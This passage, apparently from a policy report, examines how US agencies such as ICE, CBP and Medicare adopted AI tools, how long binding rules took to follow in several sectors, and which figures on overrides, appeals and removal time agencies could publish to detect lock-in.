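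The entry for Mobile Fortify shows the difference. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used this app since May 2025 to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. In response to the form's question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE says it has "sufficient monitoring protocols". It gives no results or error rate, so a reader can't tell how often the app identifies the wrong person. ICE also says it doesn't test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to Customs and Border Protection.

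The department has also left tools out of its public AI inventory. EconoTimes reports that the department's inspector general found 66 uses that officials had listed internally but kept off the public list without a formal justification. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) cites lawsuit records showing that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. The gap is smaller at Customs and Border Protection, which had 62 active systems in those records and now lists about 60.

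### Other sources of data

Other public sources cover more sectors, but each has its own blind spot.

| Source | Coverage | Frequency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | US firms with employees | Every two weeks | Leaves out government |
| FDA's list of AI-enabled devices | Devices the FDA has authorized | Irregular | Doesn't show whether anyone uses them |
| Federal hospital IT surveys | US hospitals | Yearly | Counts each hospital once, however much AI it uses |
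| OECD surveys and case collections | National governments | Every few years | Counts countries or chosen examples |
| Trackers of laws and court orders | Bills, laws and judges' orders | Continuous | Gives narrow and broad rules equal weight |

In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. That gives a *k* of about 0.54 a year, close to the slow case and less than half the rate among lawyers. The bureau later asked about AI in any business function, and the figure soon passed 15%, but part of the jump between the two series reflects the new wording. The sector figures are also too broad to isolate the professions that matter here, because the bureau groups law firms with architects and accountants, and hospitals with day care centers.

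The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries by July 2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most reached the market because their makers showed they were similar enough to an existing device. The list is a poor guide to adoption because it may include devices that no hospital buys, and it leaves out widely used tools such as Epic's Deterioration Index, which hundreds of hospitals used although the FDA had never vetted it.

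The federal hospital surveys are better because hospitals report their use directly. The share of hospitals with predictive models in their records rose from 66% to 71% in a year, which gives a *k* of only 0.23. But a hospital counts as a user whether it runs a model in one ward or all of them. Surveys of institutions can therefore miss much of the later spread, when delegation is most likely to grow.

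The OECD's data have the same problem on a larger scale, since a government with one AI project counts as a user. Its 2025 report on AI in government contains 200 examples from 11 areas of work. The examples show what governments have tried, but because researchers picked them, they can't show how fast AI use is spreading.

Trackers that count rules can understate how many people the rules cover. When Florida's supreme court replaced several local orders on AI with one statewide duty, the number of orders fell, although more lawyers had to follow the same rule. Counts of bills overstate rulemaking because most bills never become law.

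Nearly all of these sources count tools, users or rules. None measures the deference rate *d*, so none shows how many decisions people have delegated to AI. Charlotin's database comes closest, because it records cases in which someone relied on AI without checking it, but it includes only those a court noticed.

### How many months the rules took

The available dates allow a rough comparison of how long rules took. In the table, a negative lag means the rule came first. Wide use means that half of the people or institutions that could use the AI do so.

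| Sector and event | First use | First binding rule | Lag in months | Lag if guidance counts | Lag from wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: ChatGPT available for research | November 2022 | New York's rule on filings, June 2026 | 42 | 12 | About 15 |
| Medicine: Utah's AI recommends prescription renewals | December 2025 | Utah's agreement with Doctronic, October 2025 | −2 | −20 | Not reached |
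| Civilian government: ICE's Hurricane Score | February 2019 | Duty to stop uses without safeguards, December 2024 | 70 | 22 | No data |
| Regulators: AI in Medicare's WISeR reviews | January 2026 | Clinician must review denials, January 2026 | 0 | 0 | Not reached |
| Defense: AI helps find targets for US strikes | Early 2024, when officials confirmed it | None known for software that recommends targets | About 34 so far | −48 | No data |

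The guidance dates refer to guidance from the California bar (November 2023) and the Federation of State Medical Boards (April 2024), the executive order on federal AI (December 2020) and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI (February 2020). For WISeR, both columns use the requirement to review denials.

Whether rules came first seems to depend more on how the AI came into use than on the sector. Utah and Medicare launched their programs openly, so officials had to set terms beforehand. Lawyers could start using ChatGPT without approval, and ICE introduced its score before the government had any rules specific to AI.

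The choice of rule affects the lag just as much. In law, the lag is 42 months for New York's rule, 12 for the California guidance and six for Judge Starr's order, which covers one courtroom. If the old duty to check filings was enough, there was no lag. In defense, the lag hasn't ended unless guidance counts as a rule. If it does, the Pentagon's principles came four years before adoption, although they are too general to settle who chooses a target.

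Measuring the lag in law from wide use instead of first use cuts it to about 15 months, assuming adoption kept growing at its 2023–2024 rate. An optimist could reasonably prefer this measure, because a handful of early users rarely justifies a new rule. But it would also leave out the time a legislature spent waiting until half the profession depended on AI, the assumed point of lock-in in the earlier examples.

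Five cases can't establish a typical lag, and choosing different start and end events could reverse a sector's result. For medicine, the lag would be 73 to 84 months if measured from Epic's first sepsis model in 2018 to the January 2025 requirement that vendors disclose how they tested such tools. By then, more than two-thirds of hospitals had predictive models in their record systems.

The table also includes only AI use that somebody announced or exposed, because delegation that nobody noticed has no known start date. An average of the completed lags would be too short, since it would leave out every case that still has no rule.

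A long lag between adoption and rules isn't necessarily harmful. ICE used the Hurricane Score for almost six years before the first binding deadline, yet it could still retire the tool. Whether a rule comes in time depends on the date of lock-in, when a tool becomes too hard to drop, and no public source records that date.

### What agencies should measure

OMB's form has a field for whether people can appeal, but none for how many appeal, how many win, how often staff reject an AI's output, or how long they take to review it. Agencies could add those figures for high-impact uses and for the 110 uses that they presumed were high-impact but then ruled were not.

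Override rates and review times should be cheap to collect, because software can log both. Agencies should publish them together, since readers can't tell from a low override rate alone whether staff examined the cases. Nobody should set targets for either figure, because managers could meet them by telling staff to leave files open or reject a few recommendations for show.

These logs also omit whatever the AI doesn't show people. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, describes border towers that alert agents when they detect a person. DHS ruled that the towers weren't high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Agents can reject false alerts, but they have no chance to correct the software when it misses someone. To measure those misses, staff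 would have to watch a random sample of footage that produced no alert.

AI can also shape the file that a reviewer reads. According to Mackler, the Hurricane Score was higher for people whom ICE was already monitoring more closely. A higher score could then justify closer monitoring. An officer who read the whole file might agree with the score partly because of monitoring that earlier scores had led to.

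For **appeals**, agencies should report how many decisions people could have appealed, how many were overturned, and whether people were told that AI was involved. Mackler reports that the immigration service doesn't tell asylum applicants when an algorithm has flagged their case. If applicants don't know about the flag, a low number of appeals isn't evidence that the algorithm works well.

Testing unaided staff on a random sample of cases would show whether an agency could take decisions back from AI. The agency could publish its staff's accuracy, the time they took and how many employees can still do the work. It should report recent recruits' results separately, because experienced staff could otherwise keep the average high until they retire.

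**Removal time** is the most direct evidence on lock-in, and agencies already have some of it. The 2025 inventory includes 314 retired uses. For each one, the agency could report when it decided to stop, when staff last used the tool, what removal cost and what replaced it. Removal times are most informative when people took over the work, because switching to another AI tool shows only that the agency doesn't depend on a particular supplier. Agencies should collect these details soon, because OMB requires them to list a retired use for only one year.
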